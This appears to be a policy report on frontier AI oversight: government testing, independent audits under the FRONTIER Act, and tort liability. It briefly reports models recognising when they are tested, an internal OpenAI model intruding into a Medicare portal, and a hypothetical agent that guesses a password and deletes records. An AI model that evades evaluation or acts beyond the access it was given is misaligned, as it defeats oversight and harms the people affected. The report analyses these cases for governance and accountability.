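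The NSA's dual role is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would improve the technical quality of the reviews, but the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so the public would have to trust another part of the same security establishment.

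Political influence is harder to assess. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked staff at the civilian centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain attention and perhaps money. Neither outcome has been shown, and outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with the administration's actions as long as the centre publishes nothing.

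The British institute publishes more, though it has its own reason for caution, because a developer it embarrasses could stop cooperating. The GPT-6.2 Astra result is a weak test of its independence, because a report that a model is extraordinarily capable can also serve as advertising. A report that a company's safeguards failed would strain the relationship more.

### Time, staff and computing power

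Thirty days is plenty of time to repeat an existing test. If every run of the British cyber test took as long as the successful one, 1,000 runs would cost about $50,000, and eight copies working at once would finish them in 28 days. The schedule is much tighter when the model completes the test on its first attempt and the testers need a harder one. Studies of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory also take time, because participants can't work faster to meet a launch date. Government testers face the same statistical limits as companies, and models may recognise their tests too.

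Agents are also hard to test. In América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in simple tasks such as booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious error along the way. Testers have to examine every step, which takes far more work than scoring an answer. De Mooy adds that some risks arise only when several models work together and share tools, whereas Executive Order 14409 applies to models one at a time.

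Governments also struggle to hire people who can do this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies. The United States has had less success. The order expanded recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme launched in December 2025. However, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the programme had hired only ten people by June. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new funding and left the agencies' roles in building the benchmark unclear.

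Some of that confusion may come from dividing the work between civilian and intelligence agencies. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, described an apparent lack of coordination between them in July. This does not prove rivalry, and in October the civilian centre, an NSA unit and CISA jointly issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. But writing guidance together is easier than deciding whose test result counts when two agencies disagree about a model.

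Computing costs depend heavily on the task. The British cyber test was cheap to run, but reconstructing what hundreds of agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face was not. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) covers a panel where the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said the research groups METR and Redwood Research had worked unpaid on their 91-page report. He said they used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI and did not have access to all the relevant files. He fears that soon only people with access to expensive computing will be able to hold developers to account.

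Government programmes can depend on developers in the same way. Britain is putting £165 million into a new AI biosecurity initiative, and techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access. At face value, developers could supply more than the state to a programme that may have to judge their products, though the credits may cost them far less than that.

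### Compulsory access, public computing and shared tests

Several American proposals would make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes security testing of frontier models. Just Security compares compulsory testing before release to the stress tests that regulators impose on banks. Its proposal would let the regulator step in only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available. This would protect research from interference but leave out models that a company uses only internally.

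A government's right to test models is of limited use without enough skilled staff. The EU's AI Office can already evaluate a model without the developer's consent, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people when those powers took effect. Britain has more experienced testers but can't require developers to submit to testing. Combining legal power with experienced testers would help, although a reluctant developer could still comply slowly or provide little engineering support. A British law would also have limited reach over an American company, which could delay launching a model in Britain while selling it elsewhere.

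With enough public computing resources, a university or government laboratory could run models with published weights as often as it liked, fine-tune them and inspect their internals without anyone's permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so the laboratory would still have to buy access or have a legal right to it. At the same panel, the economist Johannes Bauer called for a body like the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. Such an office could help legislators interpret test results once they were available.

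Countries could also share the work. Ten other countries have set up bodies like the British institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other governments and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's coming presidency of the G20. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. One country could test hacking and another chemistry, so that they don't spend a short window repeating the same work. But the developer would have to let its model and the results cross borders, and the proposed Compact includes no power to compel this. The American benchmark is classified, so the NSA would also have to decide which allies could see it.

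## Would independent audits let governments trust what developers report?

Governments have too few testers to check every claim a frontier developer makes, and California's disclosure law gives officials no routine way to check any of them. An independent audit would pass much of this work to an outside organisation that reads the company's confidential records and reports its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the practice as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Financial auditors do a similar job for investors by examining invoices and other company records that investors never see, then giving an opinion that investors can read.

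### Three questions an auditor might answer

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold for hacking ability. Staff run ten tests. The model crosses the threshold in two, but its average score is below the threshold, so the company releases the model without the safeguards.

A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor compares the framework's rules for combining test results with the test logs. If the framework calls for an average and the company averaged its results, the company complied. If the framework has no such rule, the auditor can hardly find a violation, so a company that expects compliance audits has a reason to keep its framework vague.

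An adequacy audit assesses whether the framework is good enough. Here the auditor might object that a criminal needs only one successful attack, so the company should use the highest score. To make that judgement, the auditor needs knowledge of hacking as well as auditing, and some standard for what counts as "good enough".

A government may want to know whether a particular model is safe. A company could follow a sound framework exactly, and its tests could all still miss a dangerous ability. Auditors face the same limits as the developer's own evaluators, since some models can detect when they are being tested and a clean record proves little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors struggle to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

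A company that announces it has "passed an audit" has therefore told a regulator very little until it says which question the auditor answered.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this to readers of an audit report.

| Level | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
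|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | Best current practice; recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Lower, with more access to confidential information | Whether claims about risk across the company hold too | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Lower still | Similar claims, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
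| AAL-4 | Very low | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

In the example, an AAL-1 auditor could repeat the hacking tests on the released model and confirm the reported average. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview staff and read the records of the release decision, and might learn that someone had objected to using the average. Neither could rule out that the company had hidden an eleventh test. Only an AAL-4 audit would do that, and nobody yet knows how to conduct one.

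Whether an audit could have detected the Medicare breach would have depended on its level. The OpenAI model that entered the portal was for internal use only, so an auditor who examined only the company's released products would have missed it. An auditor with access to internal logs could have found the intrusion, but only by looking in the right place, which OpenAI did not do for weeks.

Because developers keep changing their models, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major changes as they happened, and use automated monitoring for the rest. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already assess models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,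 so they know the work well but also stand to benefit if demand for it grows.

### What American states have enacted

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compared the frontier AI laws of Illinois (SB 315), California and New York and found that only Illinois requires third-party audits. The requirement begins in January 2027, so it has not yet produced evidence of how well such audits work. Virginia has a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess developers under a government licence, but the law imposes no requirements.

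California has enacted two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private bodies that could certify AI developers, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that qualified. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. Neither original plan required developers to hire an auditor. Such a register helps a regulator find out who is doing audits, and complaints can expose bad ones, but neither measure affects a developer that avoids audits altogether.

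### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The most detailed audit scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It separates compliance checks from adequacy checks and requires the latter only for the biggest companies. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an earlier draft gave both jobs to licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

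| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large frontier developers: over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Very large frontier developers: over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
| Who does it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, and in which the developer has none | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
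| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| How often | Yearly | Continuing work, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Records, staff and systems, including unredacted documents | Same |

Very large developers need both. The assessment also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which many disclosure rules barely reach.

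Because a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, a company that spent $20 billion in three years on models it kept to itself, and earned only $40 million, would not count even as "large". It would need no audit, although outsiders would know less about its models than about any other developer's. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

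To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. Officials can grant the licence only if they find every part of the plan adequate. They must revoke it if the plan proves materially misleading, the IVO seriously departs from the plan, its independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete. They must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

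That last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to record every fault it finds. It could also lead the IVO to protect its licence by listing many minor recommendations, and the developer and the government might then overlook the serious ones.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Her office released a section-by-section summary on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would also leave stronger state laws in force.

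The July bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, unless it passes first. Trahan's party will then control the House, so her revision may be a better guide to what Congress debates in 2027. Auditing self-improvement would be hard because, to check how much AI systems had contributed to a new model, an auditor would have to follow thousands of changes to code and training data, many of which no employee had read.

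### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk?

The bill uses cost-benefit analysis to assess whether safeguards are adequate. They are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits. The worst plausible incident would kill a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, a round figure of the same order as those US agencies use, the incident would cost $10 trillion. Let *p* be the probability that it happens. The model meets the standard if:

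$40 billion > *p* × $10 trillion

The break-even probability is 0.4%, or one in 250. At one in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 billion and the model passes easily. At one in 100, it is $100 billion and the model fails badly.

The IVO's verdict thus depends on whether the probability is closer to one in 100 or one in 1,000, and no existing evaluation can determine that for an event that has never happened. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill does not specify how to value a life, over what period to count the benefits, or whose forecast of those benefits to use, although the Commerce Department could specify some of this by regulation. The developer will probably have the most detailed forecast, and it has a strong incentive to make that forecast optimistic.

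The standard also doesn't require further safeguards once a model has passed, even when they are worth their cost. Suppose the probability is one in 1,000 and an extra safeguard costing $1 billion would halve it. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. But the model already meets the standard, and the IVO is required to recommend only the corrections needed to meet it. A rule that required every safeguard whose benefit exceeded its cost would require this one.

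The bill's approach of weighing risk against benefit still has some merit. A rule that forbade any catastrophic risk would forbid every frontier model, since nobody can prove that the risk is zero. Weighing the two at least makes the IVO state its assumptions, which officials can then challenge.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor. The bill forbids making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer.

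The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential for pollution had to commission a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 such plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with several changes:

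- The regulator's programme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was about 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made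 most of the cuts.

The experiment shows that dishonest auditing can become normal when the audited company is the auditor's customer, and that better incentives can quickly fix much of it. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. A second engineer can take a reading from the same chimney and find out whether the first was lying. Compliance audits of AI developers are fairly similar, since a second auditor can check whether the company ran a required test and whether the logs match the report. But no measurement can settle whether a framework is good enough. If a second IVO disagrees with the first about that, officials learn that the question is difficult, but not which IVO was honest.

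Random assignment is also harder, because it works best with many auditors and many clients. If five developers count as very large and three IVOs hold licences, an IVO with two clients could lose about half its assessment income by offending one of them.

The bill does contain a version of the repeated measurements, since the Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If officials ordered these assessments at random and hired a different IVO each time, they would copy one of the most useful features of the Gujarat system. If they ordered them only after something had gone wrong, an IVO would have much less to fear from giving an easy pass.

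### What financial auditing went through

American financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and legislators have spent more than two decades trying to contain it. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. An auditor in that position can lose both sets of fees by challenging the accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had not exposed, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards.

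Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, required the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years, and put independent members of the company's board in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

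Under these reforms, clients still pay their auditors, and inspectors still find a lot of poor work. The board reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and a weak audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, these audits had detailed accounting rules, a large trained profession and a regulator behind them, and frontier AI does not have any of these yet.

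Andersen's collapse also left only four big accounting firms, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen if they destroyed another. A government with three licensed IVOs would face this problem from the start. Revoking one licence would leave some developers without an assessor and the other two IVOs with more work than they could do well, so officials might put up with a bad IVO for longer than they should.

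### Evaluators who stay inside the company

An outside assessor who works inside a developer, with continuing access to its models and staff, could notice a change without waiting six months. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

The Transluce project at OpenAI is one concrete but modest step, because six weeks is a short time and the company's internal tests are a small part of what an auditor of the whole company would examine. A pilot is a sensible way to find out what access assessors need, but it cannot show whether a company would keep giving access to an assessor who found a serious fault days before a launch.

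Embedded evaluators can also lose their independence, because people who work beside a company's staff every day come to like them and share their assumptions. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its on-site inspectors can stay at one plant. Those inspectors also have a government salary and legal powers, but an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has only the access the company agreed to, and the company can decline to renew the agreement. To rely on these evaluators, a government would need at least a right to hear what they find.

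### Capture, entry and scope

An audit system can fail even if no auditor lies. The people who know enough to assess a frontier developer have often worked for one or hope to, and they may share the industry's view of which risks are real. This is a form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Licensing could make the problem worse, because officials who have never assessed a frontier model may copy the existing evaluation groups' methods into the licence requirements. Newcomers with different ideas would then struggle to qualify.

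A strict test of independence also reduces the number of eligible auditors. It might exclude any group that has taken a developer's money or used its models for free, which could rule out some of the most experienced auditors. A looser test would admit them but weaken the independence that audits are supposed to provide.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act and responds to some of these concerns. The bill sets one public standard but does not fix a testing method in law, so licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) can compete to develop better ones. The government can revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice.

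The argument about methods is sound, because a test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Competition is less reassuring, because developers are the customers, and IVOs may compete to be quick and undemanding unless officials check the results closely. Experience will not expose a bad IVO quickly either. A factory can exceed its pollution limit every day, but a catastrophe might not occur for many years even under a negligent IVO.

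The bill's drafters evidently saw some of these dangers. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and performance for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are, what keeps other organizations from becoming IVOs, and what threatens the independence of existing ones.

Both audits are deliberately limited to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine a wider range of harms, including addiction to AI systems and models that encourage self-harm. A chatbot that contributed to 200 suicides in separate conversations over a year would do more harm than many single incidents, yet an IVO could give its developer a clean report. Supporters of a narrow law can reply that a small new profession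 should start with the worst dangers, and that product liability and consumer protection law can deal with many of the others. That seems reasonable for the first few years, as long as nobody presents a clean report as proof that a product is safe in general.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, doubts that private assessors can replace the government, even for the worst dangers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances, and his bill would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. He has a point about clearances, because assessors who cannot read classified intelligence about what a hostile state is trying to build may not know which abilities to test for. But few government testers have time to read a company's internal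 records month after month, so private and government assessors could complement each other.

### What happens when an auditor finds a fault

If an IVO concludes that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, the FRONTIER Act sets a timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously |
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do |
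| Within 7 more days | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| Within 30 days of the report | The developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes the report with sensitive parts removed |

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over the wording before the government sees it. Officials can also read the full text and the evidence behind it on request, which California's law does not expressly allow.

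But the bill does not directly require the developer to fix the fault. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing the IVO access, missing a deadline or misleading the government about its response. It can reject the IVO's recommendations without being fined if it answers on time, admits that it will not follow them, sends the government the IVO's unfavourable opinion and publishes the redacted report. The Commerce Department must write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, and these will largely determine how strict the system becomes. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order against the model.

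Compliance faults are easier to punish. The bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor's finding that a company broke its framework is evidence for a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The company can avoid future violations by loosening the framework, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days of any significant change. The bill would require an IVO to judge whether the looser version was adequate only if the developer was very large.

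A second experiment, run over the same period among the same Gujarat plants, shows why the response to a fault matters as much as finding it. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) describes how the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random group of plants. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants polluted only slightly less. The regulator had mostly reserved heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections mainly found smaller breaches that it did not punish.

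The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from nearly all lawsuits, even if a catastrophe followed its favourable assessment. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since a single claim could bankrupt a small organisation, but people harmed by a model would have to seek compensation from the developer.

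## Who is liable when a frontier model causes harm?

Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack would normally sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. In the United States, most tort rules come from state courts, which developed them for things like cars, medicines and explosives. Judges are now applying those rules to AI case by case.

### Three routes to damages

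| Route | What the claimant must prove | Likely dispute over a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm | How much care was reasonable |
| Product liability for a defective design | The product had a defective design, and the defect caused the harm | Whether a model is a product, and what a safer design would look like |
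| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | Whether supplying a model is comparable to blasting with dynamite |

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the claimant must describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. Lawyers call product liability "strict" because the claimant need not show carelessness, but comparing designs reintroduces much of the argument about reasonable care.

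Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies even to a company that took every reasonable precaution. Under the American Law Institute's current restatement of the law, which many courts consult, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. If a developer defends against a negligence claim by arguing that no amount of care could have prevented the harm, it helps the claimant meet the first condition. The second is harder to apply, because few companies train frontier models but huge numbers of people use them. Courts have generally refused to apply this form of liability to gun manufacturers, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns.

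### Why nobody can fill in the Hand formula

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden (*B*) was less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*):

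*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* has to be the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer could check the identity of anyone who asks its model for help breaking into computer networks. The check would cost $6 million a year, including lost customers, and a hospital shutdown would cost $150 million. If the check cuts the yearly chance of a shutdown from 10% to 4%, it prevents an expected loss of $9 million, which is more than the check costs, so the developer is negligent for leaving it out. If the chance falls only from 2% to 1%, the expected saving is $1.5 million and the developer is not negligent.

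That second answer is incomplete because the same check would also protect water companies, banks and everyone else. If it prevents another $5 million of expected losses elsewhere, the total is $6.5 million and the developer would again count as negligent.

Before a lawsuit, the claimant knows little about any of these numbers, since the developer holds the records of what safeguards cost and how often people misuse the model. The developer doesn't know all of them either. It can measure the computing cost of a check but can only guess how many honest security engineers the check would drive away. Nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate *P*, and both the models and the attackers change within months. Safety evaluations don't provide *P* because they estimate what a model can do but not how many criminals will try to use it.

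Catastrophic harm makes the calculation harder. If the check also removed a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, that alone would be worth $100 million, but it would be worth only $1 million if the chance were one in a million. The verdict could depend on a probability that nobody can measure, as with the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against risk.

Juries usually look at what rival companies do, what the defendant promised and what its own staff advised, rather than doing this arithmetic. A developer's published safety framework is useful evidence because a company that promised a precaution can hardly claim it was impractical. Following industry custom is not a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless, as Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios.

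### A hospital attack, step by step

Suppose a criminal subscribes to an agent that a twelve-person firm sells for managing computer networks. The firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The criminal claims that a hospital has hired him to test its defences. The agent finds a server that the hospital had neglected to update, breaks in and locks the patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away for four days, and a woman who has had a stroke dies after a long detour. The police never find the criminal, and the woman's family sues the firm, the developer and the hospital for negligence.

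The family must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Companies must generally take reasonable care not to harm others, but American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The family will therefore argue that the developer supplied a dangerous tool, while the developer will argue that it merely failed to stop a criminal. The hospital would face another obstacle if it sued for lost income, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

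On breach, the parties will argue over what each company should have done. The firm could have made customers prove they were authorised to test a network. The developer could have required its business customers to run this check, or watched for signs of an attack. If the developer's monitoring system had flagged the account and nobody followed up, the family would have a much better case than it could make using the Hand formula.

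Both companies will then argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the death. A crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, as when a hotel gives a guest's key to a stranger who then robs the room. Frontier developers would find it difficult to argue that they could not foresee this kind of misuse, since they test their models for it and publish the results. The developer could still argue that the lie, the firm's weak checks and the hospital's old server made this attack too remote from its conduct.

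The family's hardest step may be proving factual causation, which means showing that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the death. In a hypothetical 100 similar attacks, an identity check would have stopped 60 of the attackers, but 18 of those would have succeeded with another tool, perhaps a model with published weights. The check would therefore have spared 42 hospitals. A 42% chance for any one hospital is too low to meet the standard, so the developer can win all 100 cases, even though it could have prevented $6.3 billion in losses at $150 million per hospital. If the check had stopped 80 attackers and 24 of those had succeeded with another tool, the chance would be 56%, and the developer could lose every case, including the 44 in which the check would have made no difference.

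The family must also prove that the woman would have lived if the ambulance had gone to the nearest hospital. German prosecutors investigated a similar death after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020. They concluded they could not prove the delay had killed the patient, who was already seriously ill. A civil court requires less certainty than a criminal one, but it would need the same kind of medical evidence.

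If the family gets this far, the jury divides the blame, say 50% to the criminal, 20% each to the firm and the developer, and 10% to the hospital. Suppose damages are $8 million: $3 million for financial losses and $5 million for losses such as companionship. California makes each defendant liable for all of the financial losses but only for its own share of the rest. The family could therefore collect $4 million from the developer, which could then try to recover part of it from the others. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $1.6 million. The small firm might be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes, and nobody can collect from the criminal.

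Under product liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove causation. The family would also have to show either that the model itself had a defective design or that the developer took a substantial part in building the model into the agent. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of firms could deny that it took such a part.

### When the agent acts without instruction

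The same agent could also cause harm with no criminal involved. A medical supplier might ask it when the hospital can take delivery of a scanner. The delivery page requires a login, so the agent guesses a password. It then tries to repair an error it finds and deletes a file that the patient records depend on.

Some of the earlier defences no longer apply. No outsider committed a crime that could break the chain of causation, and nobody can argue that the supplier would have attacked the hospital with another tool. If the firm kept good logs, they will show which command caused the shutdown.

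The parties then dispute whether anyone should have expected this behaviour and what they should have done about it. A developer's claim that it was a freak event is much less convincing after the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents of 2026. The family could argue that the developer should have trained the model to stop at a login page, or that the firm should have made the agent ask before using any password. The supplier probably did nothing wrong.

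An employer is automatically liable for what its staff do wrong at work. That rule does not apply easily to an AI agent, because software is not a legal person that can commit a tort. Anyone harmed by an agent still has to show that a company behind it was careless or that a product was defective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can be difficult when nobody can identify how and when the failure occurred. In an article on the report, lawyers at Hogan Lovells contrast this warning with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's suggestion that existing law can deal with most AI harms. They also doubt that uncertainty alone would excuse a company that failed to take ordinary care.

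A California law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, neither the firm nor the developer in the second hospital case could defend itself by blaming the agent's own choice.

The law bars a developer from pleading that "the model decided to do it", but it does not presume that the developer was careless. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. The developer could argue, for example, that nobody could reasonably have predicted the deletion. That argument is close to the barred one, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

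### Where the courts stand

Most of the leading cases concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked at length with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the Character.AI app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

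The ruling also matters for companies that supply the underlying model. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure and had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), the judge found that this could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how unusually close Google and Character.AI were. Character.AI's technology began inside Google, which later licensed it and hired key engineers back. A developer that only sells access to a model would have a much better defence.

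Judge Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called this a mistake, and the free-speech group FIRE considers her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No appeal court resolved the question. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The speech defence would probably matter less in the hospital example, because the complaint there is about breaking into a server.

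Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. *Raine* is now one of 12 lawsuits that a California court is handling together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of them allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding suicide. If a court accepts that, the claimants can use the criminal statute as the standard of care and avoid arguing about the costs of precautions and the probability of harm. The cases are at an early stage, and the judge was still approving their lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

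The suits over a school shooting in Canada are closer to the hospital example, because the victims were strangers to the company. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content without telling the police, and she later opened another. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the claimants allege two employees had considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

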